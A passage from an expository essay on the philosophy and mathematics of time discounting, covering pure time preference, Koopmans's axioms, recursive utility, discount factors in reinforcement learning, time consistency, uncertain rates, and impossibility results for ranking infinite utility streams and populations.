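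It is also unclear whose ties should count. A government that favours its citizens' grandchildren over their more distant descendants would presumably also favour them over foreigners alive today, whereas Stern and Nordhaus wanted a policy for the world. Responding to Parfit's objections, Mogensen acknowledges that discounting for kinship seems to have several limitations, but argues that most of them disappear when a decision concerns the global community, because everyone now alive then belongs to the group that is choosing and later generations are its successors.

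The philosopher Harry Lloyd goes further and holds that nearness in time always strengthens some of our duties, including the duty to save lives. He compares this to the special obligations that most philosophers accept. He agrees that the weight must level off above zero, so he too rejects exponential discounting. Whether his comparison succeeds depends on whether living at nearby times is more like being related to someone or more like standing a few metres from them. Parfit's case of the broken glass suggests it is more like standing near them, at least for harm. Even if Lloyd is right, his view is about what particular people owe to others and gives no reason to think later welfare is worth less. It therefore supports a positive δ only in a utility function that ranks options for a particular generation.

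### One person's own future

Suppose a woman would rather have one good month now than two good months in thirty years, even though she is certain to live that long. She is discounting her own welfare by more than 2.3 per cent a year. Since nobody else loses by her choice, impartiality between people gives us no reason to criticise it.

Philosophers called time neutralists still think she is irrational. Greene's *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* defends zero discounting as the standard for judging such preferences. Plato thought that people who discount their future make a mistake like judging an object to be small because it is far away. In *Time Biases*, the philosopher Meghan Sullivan argues that a rational planner does not let arbitrary differences affect her preferences, and that a mere difference in date is arbitrary. The two later months will be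 just as real to the woman when they arrive, and she will then have reason to regret her choice.

She can defend herself by appealing to Parfit's theory of personal identity. On his view, we have reason to be especially concerned about our own future because we are psychologically connected to the people we will become, through memories, intentions and traits of character. These connections weaken over the years, so it can be rational to care less about our distant future. But the more her older self is like another person, the more harming that self is like harming someone else, and Parfit concluded that great imprudence is morally wrong.

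The philosopher Arif Ahmed thinks the usual version of this defence fails. On that version, we have two reasons to care about our future selves: direct psychological connections and continuity, which is an unbroken chain of such connections. Ahmed argues that a person who gives weight to both will discount in a way that others can exploit. Direct connections weaken over the years, but the chain may last as long as the person does, so their combined weight would fall quickly at first and then level off. The discount rate would therefore not be constant, and people whose rate changes may come to reject their own earlier plans.

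Another defence of discounting within a life does not depend on personal identity. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019) points out that if satisfying people's preferences is what is good for them, we have to count a preference for earlier enjoyment like any other, even if it is groundless. Many of our preferences are groundless, such as an attachment to a basketball team. The argument does not extend to trade-offs between generations, because no one person's preference about her own life would settle them.

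A social utility function could therefore respect how people discount their own future welfare without discounting later generations, by weighting welfare by age instead of date. If everyone discounts at 2 per cent a year from the age of 20, welfare at 60 gets a weight of 0.45 in every generation, and people who turn 20 a century from now count as much as those who turn 20 today.

### What experts recommend

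In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on social discounting. They asked for a recommended long-term discount rate for goods and for its components, including pure time preference. The recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, with a mean of 2.27 per cent and a median of 2 per cent. More than three-quarters of the experts found the median rate acceptable. For pure time preference, the median answer was 0.5 per cent and the most common was zero. Most experts did not simply apply the Ramsey equation when they chose their overall rate.

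In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023) put similar questions to philosophers and also found strong support for 2 per cent. When they used both groups' answers in an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, both supported policies in line with the United Nations climate targets. However, only 29 philosophers took part, all with expertise in discounting, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

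Philosophers and economists who agree on a discount rate of 2 per cent may still disagree about pure time preference. With η = 1, δ = 0 and growth of 2 per cent give the same rate as δ = 1 per cent and growth of 1 per cent. The philosophers also gave different ethical reasons from the economists, and one philosopher thought it acceptable, and sometimes obligatory, to give more weight to those nearer and dearer to us.

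The February 2026 edition of HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the British discount rate for short-term projects at 3.5 per cent, and HM Treasury applies 3.0 per cent to years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. In an independent review commissioned by HM Treasury, Freeman and Groom recommended in June 2026 that the initial rate be lowered to 3 per cent but that pure time preference stay at 0.5 per cent.

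## Must utility be a discounted sum with a constant rate?

The disputes about δ in the last section took for granted that the weight of later welfare falls at a constant yearly rate and that we add up the weighted amounts. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced this model in 1937. With β = 1/(1 + δ), the value of a stream of outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on is

u(x₀) + βu(x₁) + β²u(x₂) + …

where u(x) is the utility of a single period. Becker and Boyd, in their survey of alternatives, remark that economists favoured such sums because they simplify the mathematics and pushed the question of plausibility aside. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, asked what preferences between endless streams must be like for a formula of this kind to represent them.

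### From preferences to a sum

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaned-up version of his axioms. The person's preferences are complete and transitive, and what happens in the first period matters to her. The other main conditions are:

- Stationarity: if two streams have the same first period, removing it and bringing everything else forward by one period does not change which stream is better.
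- Separability of the first two periods: which of two combinations for these periods is better does not depend on what comes afterwards, as long as it is the same in both streams.
- Continuity: small changes in outcomes do not make a stream suddenly much better or worse.
- Tail robustness: if a stream is better than some constant stream, it remains better when we replace everything after a distant enough date with the constant outcome.

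Stationarity gives the value of a stream a recursive form. When two streams start with the same period, she ranks them by what follows, and she ranks what follows as she would if it started today. The value U of a stream therefore depends only on today's outcome and the value of the rest:

U(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = W(x₀, U(x₁, x₂, …))

W need not be a sum with a fixed weight. Suppose that welfare each year lies between 0 and 10, and that someone with welfare w this year values a stream at w plus 0.5 + 0.04w times the value of the rest, so that she is more patient in good years. She can have welfare of 10 this year and 0 next year, or 5 in both years. If every later year has 0, the two streams are worth 10 and 8.5, and she prefers the first. If every later year has 10, they are worth 55 and 57.5, and she prefers the second. Her preferences satisfy stationarity but violate separability, because her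 ranking of the two options depends on welfare in later years that is the same under both.

Separability turns the recursive form into a sum. Stationarity already makes the later periods separable from the first. If the first two periods are also separable from the rest, every set of periods is separable, and by a standard theorem we can write the value of a stream as f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. By stationarity, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … ranks streams that start next year as f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂) + … would rank them if they started today. Two such sums can give the same ranking only if they differ at most in their unit and zero points. So, apart from constants, f₁ is some multiple β of f₀, f₂ is the same multiple of f₁, and so on. Writing u for f₀ gives Samuelson's formula.

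Tail robustness ensures that β is less than 1. Koopmans thus derived impatience from axioms that do not mention it. His derivation requires an infinite stream, so it does not settle whether δ should be zero.

Koopmans, like Savage, required too many preferences, in his case over all streams, and did not notice that this makes u bounded. If u had no upper limit, some stream would have a utility of at least 1/βᵗ in each period t. Every period would then add at least 1 to the sum, as every toss does in the St Petersburg gamble, making the sum infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues solve the problem as Wakker did for Savage, by requiring preferences only over streams that satisfy tail robustness and are exactly as good as some constant stream. Then u can be unbounded, but utility must be discounted faster than it grows. For example, if utility is proportional to consumption and consumption grows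 by 2 per cent a year, δ has to be above 2 per cent.

### One coin for two years

Suppose a good year has welfare 9 and a bad year has welfare 1. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether the next two years are both good or both bad. In a second gamble, it decides which year is good and which is bad. In either gamble, each year has an even chance of being good, so the expected sum of welfare is the same, with or without discounting. Many people still prefer the second gamble because it guarantees them a good year.

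A defender of the sum can reply that a bad year is worse if it follows another bad year, so its welfare number should then be less than 1. But someone may still prefer to spread the risk even when the welfare numbers include all such effects. Bastianello and Faro (2019) show in *Choquet expected utility across time without lotteries* that a strong form of stationarity leads to the expected discounted sum, and that allowing for hedging requires a weaker form of stationarity.

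We could express the preference for hedging by applying a curved function f to the total, as in the first section's formula. If f is the square root, a certain two-year total of 10 is better than an even chance of 18 or 2. But then past welfare can affect choices about the future. Someone with a past total of 0 prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 10 or nothing, since √4 = 2 and half of √10 is about 1.6, but she prefers the gamble if her past total is 100.

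Recursive utility offers another way. David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed it for choices under risk in 1978, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin gave it its best-known form in 1989. It keeps Koopmans's idea that the value of a stream depends on today and the value of the rest, and calculates that value in two steps:

1. Replace the uncertain value of the future with the sure value that she considers equally good.
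2. Combine this sure value with today's outcome.

The formula for step 1 expresses her attitude to risk, and the formula for step 2 expresses her attitude to differences between periods. In the Ramsey equation, η determines both attitudes, so a planner who thinks that extra consumption matters much less to richer descendants must also be very cautious about risk.

Suppose that in step 1 she averages the square roots of the possible values and squares the result, so that an even chance of 18 or 2 is worth 8. Suppose also that in step 2 she adds welfare without discounting. The table also includes a separate coin for each year.

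| Coins | Expected sum | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|
| One coin decides which year is good | 10 | 10 |
| One coin makes both years good or both bad | 10 | 8 |
| One coin for each year, both tossed at the start | 10 | 8.97 |
| One coin for each year, the second tossed after the first year | 10 | 8.53 |

The last two rows contain the same outcomes with the same probabilities, but she prefers to learn the results early, even if she can do nothing with the information. Kreps and Porteus meant to allow for this preference. People do pay to end their uncertainty about a medical test, but if they do so because waiting is unpleasant, the unpleasantness should be counted in the welfare of the waiting period. The woman in the example would pay even if she felt no anxiety. Anyone who thinks that only outcomes and their probabilities matter will therefore think that separating the two attitudes does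 not justify accepting this preference.

In the standard recursive model, the past does not affect the agent's preferences. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets it affect both steps and adds an axiom under which the agent always agrees with her later self.

### Goals as sums of rewards

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent learns by trial and error to maximise a sum of numerical rewards, usually discounted by a constant factor γ, which plays the same role as β. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of such rewards.

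Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a constant discount factor cannot represent some apparently reasonable preferences. In a simplified version of his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever. It starts on a high path or a middle path and can move at any time to a low path, which is worth 100 from then on. Suppose we want the utilities in the middle column below.

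| Plan | Intended utility | Utility with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One step on the high path, then the low path | 85 | 85 |
| One step on the middle path, then the low path | 88 | 88 |
| The high path for ever | 50 | −50 |
| The middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

With γ = 0.9, the low path has a utility of 90 when it starts one step later, so the reward for a step must be −5 on the high path and −2 on the middle path. Walking for ever on those paths then has utilities of −50 and −20, which reverses the intended order. Any other constant factor below 1 also reverses it. But a factor of 0.7 and a reward of 15 on the high path, with a factor of 0.88 and a reward of 0 on the middle path, give all four intended utilities.

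Pitis derives such variable factors from seven axioms. Four of them are versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to pairs of a starting state and a policy. The others are:

- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies are equally good if they always lead to the same behaviour from the same starting state.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for the next step in the same way before and after its current action.
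- Horizon continuity: following a policy for more and more steps before switching to another brings the utility closer to that of following it for ever.

Dynamic consistency implies that the utilities of plans before and after an action represent the same preferences over gambles, so they can differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The change of zero is the reward for the action, and the change of unit is its discount factor. This factor may exceed 1, provided that the agent discounts in the long run. Some economists had ruled this out because repeating the same action for ever could then make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible. For example, a chess player cannot keep making the same opening move with the same pawn.

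He also proves that, for any constant factor below 1, some rewards give the best policy its correct utility. In our example, the agent should move to the low path immediately, and the rewards for γ = 0.9 make it do so. Only the ranking of inferior plans is wrong, but that error matters if the agent never finds the best plan.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over gambles between histories, which record everything the agent has observed and done. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone are enough if the reward may depend on the entire history, since we can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, they add an axiom called Temporal γ-Indifference. It requires that inserting a given experience before each of two histories multiplies the difference in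 utility between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that experience. If we let γ exceed 1, this is equivalent to Koopmans's stationarity for gambles. The preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the utility of a history is

reward of the first step + γ(first step) × utility of the rest

The bounded function 1 − exp(−x/100) from the third section has this form if x is total undiscounted welfare and no period has negative welfare. A period with welfare w has a reward of 1 − exp(−w/100) and a factor of exp(−w/100). Each happy year that adds 1 to the total lowers the weight of everything after it by about 1 per cent. Someone with this function therefore appears to discount the future at 1 per cent a year while her life goes well, although she has no pure time preference. A neutral year with w = 0 has a factor of 1, so delay alone does not reduce the weight of later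 welfare. She would also rather the coin determined which year is good. Her past total does not affect her choices.

Other goals do not satisfy the axioms. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and has to press the left button in one and the right button in the other, but it does not matter which room gets which button. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward that depends only on the current room and button can express goals of this kind, because the better button in the second room depends on which one the robot pressed in the first. This goal violates Temporal γ-Indifference, but a reward that also depends on the previous button can express it.

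Memory does not help with goals that violate the other axioms. Suppose a taxi must maximise expected earnings while using at most 10 litres of fuel on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses 10 litres, while plan B earns 8 and uses 12, so A is better because B breaks the limit. If the taxi instead follows each plan with probability one half and otherwise stays parked, A earns 2.5 on average and uses 5 litres, while B earns 4 and uses 6. Both are now within the limit, so B is better, which violates independence. As with Allais's gambles, one can reject either the preferences or the axiom. Someone who gives some goals absolute priority over others violates continuity instead, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory for such priorities.

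The result also depends on how we compare policies that run forever. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, beyond some length, the histories it produces are always at least as good. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural choice but only one of several. They mention newer work in which the agent tracks a running total, so its goal can be to keep that total within a given range.

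### When plans reverse

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting explains this with a weight such as 1/(1 + 0.2t) for a reward t days away. If we treat dollars as utility, the $100 is initially worth 14.3 and the $110 is worth 15.3. After 30 days, they are worth 100 and 91.7.

Such reversals can leave an agent with nothing. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that cares only about the current step and the next. It can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. It waits one step for the 2/3, but then prefers to wait another step for the 3/4, and it keeps waiting in this way without ever collecting anything. If it foresees this, it can treat its later selves as other players in a game. This game has two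 equilibria, one in which it would collect at odd-numbered steps and one in which it would collect at even-numbered steps. It does best to wait one step and take the 2/3.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on how far away a reward is, plans are safe from reversal only under exponential discounting. A choice between rewards 30 and 31 days away becomes, after 30 days, a choice between rewards today and tomorrow. For the preference to stay the same whatever the rewards, the weight must fall by the same proportion between days 30 and 31 as between today and tomorrow, and likewise for every other delay.

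This argument assumes that a person discounts in the same way whenever she chooses. The economist Yoram Halevy distinguished three conditions in 2015. For someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, they are:

- Stationarity: today, she also prefers $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31 days.
- Time invariance: 30 days from now, she will again prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day.
- Time consistency: whatever she now prefers between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, she will still prefer on day 30.

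Any two of these conditions imply the third. Someone with hyperbolic weights satisfies time invariance but not stationarity, so her plans can reverse. If her preferences also change with age or date, she may be time-consistent without being stationary. In Halevy's experiments, at least half of the participants were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent participants had stationary preferences, so something other than a special preference for the present caused their reversals.

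Lattimore and Hutter consider agents that may use a new list of discount weights at each time. They prove that such an agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when each later list is a positive multiple of the original list over the remaining periods. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes a ranking. But if the ratio between two dates' weights changed, we could offer rewards on those dates that the agent would rank one way now and the other way later. Small deviations from this rule, such as rounding errors, do little harm.

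The rate may therefore vary as long as each date keeps the same weight. For example, someone can give full weight to every year until 2080 and none to later years. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) discusses power discounting, in which the weight depends on the agent's age. If a year at age t has weight 1/t², a person discounts at about 10 per cent a year at age 20 and 5 per cent at age 40. She does not reverse her plans, because at 20 she already applied the lower rate to her forties.

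Time consistency alone therefore doesn't justify a constant rate. We must also assume stationarity or time invariance. Time invariance seems reasonable for a government that wants each generation to follow the same rule, but less reasonable for a person whose concern for the future grows with age.

### An uncertain rate

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman considered a planner who knows that the rate is constant but does not know what it is. Suppose that rates of 1 and 5 per cent are equally likely. The planner should then use the average of the two possible weights:

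| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Constant rate with the same weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.760 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.051 | 0.0000004 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

The two rates, 1 and 5 per cent, average 3 per cent, but the effective rate falls towards 1 per cent over time. After 300 years the 5 per cent case adds almost nothing to the average weight, so the average is about half the weight at 1 per cent, which is 180 times the weight at a constant 3 per cent. HM Treasury's official rates also fall for more distant years, though less steeply.

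Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, show that with any finite number of possible rates, the effective rate approaches the lowest. If the possible rates instead follow an exponential distribution with mean L, the average weight is 1/(1 + Lt), which is the hyperbolic formula. (They describe an average over people with different rates, which has the same mathematics but raises further questions.)

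An impatient person and an uncertain planner can therefore have the same weights today but act differently later. Suppose the two rates are possible yearly risks of extinction. If humanity survives for a century, that is evidence for the lower risk, and its probability rises from 50 to 98 per cent. The planner will then discount the following decade at about 1.1 per cent a year, the rate her original weights implied for that decade, so her plan for the case in which humanity survives has not changed. The impatient person's weights depend only on delay, so he will start again at 2.8 per cent and may abandon his plan.

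Averaging is more controversial when the uncertain rate is a return on capital. In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that we could average the future value of an investment instead of the present value of a future benefit. After a century, $1 grows to $2.70 at 1 per cent or $131.50 at 5 per cent. The average is about $67, which corresponds to a constant return of 4.3 per cent, whereas averaging present values gives 1.7 per cent. In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman argued that the two methods agree if we also account for how much an extra dollar is worth in each case, and that the long-run rate should then decline towards its lowest possible value.

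A more cautious planner might judge a project by whichever discount rate gives it the lowest value, rather than averaging across rates. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024) propose this rule in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, with an adjustment in the project's favour for less credible rates. If 1 and 5 per cent are the only credible rates, this planner would refuse to give up one unit now for two in 50 years, because the two units are worth only 0.17 now at 5 per cent. She would also refuse to take one unit now in exchange for giving up two in 50 years, because those two are worth 1.22 now at 1 per cent. Unlike the planner who averages and learns, she is not time-consistent.

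## Can endless futures and infinite populations be ranked without discounting?

A utility stream is a list of welfare levels, one for each year or generation. If streams never end, adding up their welfare with equal weights may not rank them. The streams (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) both add up to infinity, so they tie, although the second is better in every year. Applying a bounded function to the totals doesn't break the tie, because both totals are then at its upper limit. Discounting at 5 per cent a year does, because it makes the streams worth 21 and 42. Ord notes that economists commonly give this as a reason for pure time preference, but it is a reason of convenience, unrelated to whether later welfare matters less.

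The problem remains even if we are certain that humanity will die out. Ord's earlier example had a constant yearly risk of unknown size, but a known risk that declines over time can cause the same problem. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,001 in the first year, 1 in 1,002 in the second, and so on. The probability of surviving t years is then 1,000/(1,000 + t), which is 1/2 after a thousand years and about 1/1,000 after a million. This probability approaches zero, so the future is certain to be finite. But its expected length is the sum of these probabilities over all years, which is infinite. If every year has welfare 1, the expected total is also infinite, and doubling every year's welfare leaves it infinite.

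### Rearranging the years

Instead of starting from a sum, we can ask what any impartial ranking of streams should satisfy. The Pareto principle says that a stream is better than another if it is better in some year and worse in none. Full anonymity says that two streams are equally good if they contain the same welfare levels in a different order. No ranking satisfies both, as these two streams show:

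| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |

A is better than B in years 2, 6, 10 and so on, and never worse, so the Pareto principle implies that A is better overall. But both streams have infinitely many good years and infinitely many bad ones, so we can turn A into B by moving A's nth good year to the position of B's nth good year, for every n, and doing the same with the bad years. Full anonymity then implies that the streams are equally good.

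The usual response is to require only finite anonymity, which covers rearrangements of finitely many years. Some endless rearrangements can also be treated as making no difference without violating the Pareto principle. If we swap years 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on for ever, any year that gains has a partner that loses, so the Pareto principle doesn't rank either stream above the other. The same holds for swapping years 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. But we can't treat both kinds of swap as making no difference. Applied to (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), the first gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), and the second then gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which the Pareto principle ranks below the original because it lacks the first good year.

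Fatalini and Serafin (2026) state the general rule in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system*. A family of rearrangements is compatible with the Pareto principle exactly when repeating any of them, or any combination of them, eventually returns each year to its starting place. Repeating the two swaps together moves year 1 to year 3, then to year 5, then to year 7, and never returns it to its starting place.

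The Pareto principle also makes some delays bad. If we insert a neutral year at the start of (1, 2, 3, …), we get (0, 1, 2, 3, …). Subtracting 1 from every year of the original stream gives the same result, so the delayed stream must be worse. Even someone with no pure time preference has to prefer that the original stream start sooner.

### Complete rankings that nobody can describe

The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive ranking of all streams satisfies both finite anonymity and the Pareto principle. But any such ranking has to be very irregular.

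The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that a ranking satisfying finite anonymity and the Pareto principle cannot be continuous if the distance between two streams is the largest difference in any one year. Take a stream that has 0 in year 1 and later contains 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1. Move the 1 to year 1, the 0.9 to where the 1 was, and so on down to the 0, which goes where the 0.1 was. Year 1 rises from 0 to 1, and ten other years lose 0.1 each. If the stream also contains 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, we can do the same with a hundred losses of 0.01, and with finer steps the losses can be as small as we like. By finite anonymity, each rearranged stream is exactly as good as the original. These streams come ever closer to one that differs from the original only in having 1 in year 1. A continuous ranking would have to make that stream exactly as good as the original too, but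 by the Pareto principle it is better.

This need not worry someone who wants to add up welfare. A thousand losses of 0.001 cancel one gain of 1, so a measure of distance that treats those losses as negligible is unsuitable for that purpose.

A theorem that Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra published in 2003 is harder to dismiss. It shows that no function from streams to real numbers, continuous or not, can satisfy both principles. The proof starts by numbering all the fractions between 0 and 1. For every real number r between 0 and 1, S(r) is the stream that has welfare 1 in year n if the nth fraction is less than r, and 0 otherwise. S⁺(r) is the same stream with welfare raised from 0 to 1 in one year.

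1. S⁺(r) is better than S(r), so its number is higher. Each r therefore has a gap between two numbers.
2. If s is greater than r, S(s) has all the good years of S(r) and infinitely many others. Finite anonymity lets us move the extra good year of S⁺(r) to one of these, so S(s) is better than S⁺(r). The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps overlap, so each r has a fraction of its own. But we can number the fractions as first, second, third and so on, and nobody can do this with the real numbers between 0 and 1, because there are too many of them.

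A social utility function that takes real values therefore can't be both impartial in this sense and sensitive to every generation.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that a complete ranking with both properties is never measurable. Roughly, we can't assign a probability to the event that one randomly chosen stream is better than another. Suppose we could, and let coin tosses decide whether each year of two streams is good or bad. Rearranging finitely many years never affects which stream is better, and by a standard theorem such an event has probability 0 or 1. Each stream is equally likely to be the better one, and they can't both be better, so both probabilities are 0. Almost all streams would then be equally good, including some pairs that differ only in whether the first year is good or bad, which violates the Pareto principle.

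Proving that non-measurable sets exist requires the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians make infinitely many selections without a rule. Zame concluded that the axioms behind almost all of formal economics do not settle whether such a ranking exists, and that nobody could explicitly describe one if it did. Using a different argument, Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, concluded that every ranking that satisfies both principles is either incomplete or has no explicit description.

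Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that some complete ranking with both properties leaves almost no pairs of streams tied. This disproves Zame's further claim that any such ranking would leave almost all pairs tied. They also found the mistake in Zame's proof, and it does not affect his other theorems.

Economists disagree about whether to study rankings that nobody can write down. According to Fatalini and Serafin, Zame and Lauwers would exclude them. Fatalini and Serafin think the two principles are attractive enough to justify using set theory to keep both. They prove that a complete ranking requires strictly less of the axiom of choice than a free ultrafilter, which is used to construct Ord's hyperreal numbers. But a government still can't consult such a ranking, so in practice it has to accept an incomplete one or give up one of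 the principles.

### Running totals

The best-known incomplete ranking is the overtaking criterion, which ranks one stream above another if, from some year on, its running total stays ahead. Suppose society can either keep its wealth and have 10 this year and 1 in every later year, or invest it and have 1 this year and 2 in every later year. The criterion ranks investing higher because its running total is ahead from the eleventh year on.

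| Running total after year | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 14 | 19 | 20 | 29 |
| Invest | 1 | 9 | 19 | 21 | 39 |

Investing is ahead from year 11 onwards, so it is better. The criterion satisfies the Pareto principle, because a gain in one year with no losses keeps a stream ahead from that year on. It also satisfies finite anonymity, because rearranging finitely many years doesn't change the running totals after the last of them. But it does not rank (1, 0, 3, 0, 5, …) against (0, 2, 0, 4, 0, …), because the lead changes every year. It also doesn't avoid Koopmans's objection about saving, since investing would still be better if the present generation had to give up a million units for the same permanent gain.

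Ord's hyperreal sums also compare streams by their running totals, and changing a single year changes the sum. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) is worth the infinite number ω, and (0, 1, 1, …) is worth ω − 1. Ord finds that accepting only the comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter gives exactly the same partial ranking as the overtaking criterion. If one stream's total stays ahead from some year on, it fails to be ahead in only finitely many years, so every ultrafilter counts the years when it is ahead as a large set. If the other stream keeps catching up, some ultrafilter counts the years when it has caught up as a large set. Since a single ultrafilter would complete the ranking, Zame's and Lauwers's results explain why nobody can specify one.

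Ord acknowledges that the overtaking criterion is simpler if we only want to rank streams. Hyperreal numbers also measure how much better one stream is than another, which we need to know when the choice involves risk. Real numbers cannot do this. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends Basu and Mitra's theorem to show that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking criterion's ranking.

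### Long-run averages

We can keep ordinary numbers by giving up the Pareto principle. For example, we could rank streams by the limit of their average welfare over the first t years as t increases. This limit is 1 for (1, 1, 1, …) and 2 for (2, 2, 2, …). It also distinguishes A from B in the first table, where it is 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B, and it satisfies finite anonymity.

The drawback is that nothing in a finite period affects the long-run average. A million years of misery followed by welfare of 1 for ever has the same average as welfare of 1 from the beginning. Someone who cares only about the average would have no reason to prevent those million years, even if doing so required no sacrifice. The average may also fail to settle. If one good year is followed by two bad years, four good years, eight bad years and so on, the average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 for ever.

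Even so, Pivato (2023) argues in *Population ethics in an infinite universe* that such averages, taken over space and time, are the best way to evaluate an infinite population. The case for them is stronger when we consider people rather than years.

### People have no natural order

Physicists take seriously the possibility that the universe has infinite volume, in which case it probably contains infinitely many people. Ord compares a universe in which 99 per cent of the people on every planet are happy and 1 per cent are miserable with one in which the proportions are reversed. The happier universe seems obviously better. But both contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, so we can list the people in either universe with 99 happy people for each miserable one, or with 99 miserable people for each happy one. Running totals and averages therefore depend on the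 order in which we list people.

We could use location to order the sum by adding up the welfare inside a sphere, letting the sphere grow, and treating the resulting totals as a hyperreal number. Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper on infinite ethics included hyperreal sums, which Ord had suggested to him. But the total can depend on where we put the sphere's centre. Imagine people living along an endless road, with a welfare of 1 per kilometre east of a bridge and −1 per kilometre west of it. Within r kilometres of the bridge, the total is 0. Within r kilometres of a house 5 kilometres east of the bridge, it is 10 for any r above 5. The average approaches 0 from any starting point, which is an advantage because physicists know of no special centre of the universe.

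Another approach needs no order, and the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed a theory of this kind in 1997. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) uses the name Additivity for a principle that compares two outcomes person by person. We add up the differences for everyone who is better off in one outcome, do the same for everyone who is better off in the other, and prefer the outcome with the larger sum. If one person loses 100 and infinitely many people gain 0.01 each, the change is an improvement. When both sums are infinite, the principle doesn't rank the outcomes, so it can't rank Ord's two universes if they contain the same people and each person is happy in one and miserable in the other.

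Some gaps like this are unavoidable if we treat everyone alike. Suppose that rearranging who gets what in the same way in two outcomes never changes which one is better. Amanda Askell discussed this requirement in her 2018 dissertation on infinite ethics. It is weaker than full anonymity, because it does not require the rearranged outcome to be as good as the original. Now divide the population into two infinite groups, with Eve in the second.

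| Outcome | Group 1 | Eve | Rest of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X⁺ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the two groups exchange places, X becomes Y and Y becomes X, so neither can be better than the other. If everyone except Eve changes places, X⁺ becomes Y and Y becomes X⁺, so neither of those can be better than the other. If X and X⁺ were both exactly as good as Y, they would be exactly as good as each other, but X⁺ is better than X because it is better for Eve and worse for nobody. At least one of X and X⁺ is therefore incomparable with Y. The axiom of choice could fill the gaps that the overtaking criterion left in ranking infinite futures, but it can't fill this one, because any complete ranking of infinite populations would have to treat some people differently from others.

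### Better for everyone, or sure to turn out better

Risk adds a further conflict. Two principles about uncertain options look almost undeniable. Under ex ante Pareto, in the form that matters here, an option that is at least as good as another for every individual is at least as good overall. Under statewise dominance, an option that is certain to have the better outcome is better.

In an example from Hong and Russell, the owner of a hotel with infinitely many guests can either use a single St Petersburg gamble to set everyone's welfare or give 2 to the first guest, 4 to the second, 8 to the third and so on. The gamble has infinite expected value for each guest, so it seems better for everyone. But suppose the gamble's coin first lands heads on the third toss. Everyone then gets 8, which is 6 more than the fixed gifts would have given the first guest and 4 more than they would have given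 the second. Every guest after the third would have been better off with the fixed gifts, by 8, 24, 56 and so on. By Additivity, the fixed gifts have the better outcome, and the same is true whichever toss first lands heads. The owner therefore knows that the fixed gifts will turn out better overall, even though the gamble is better for each guest.

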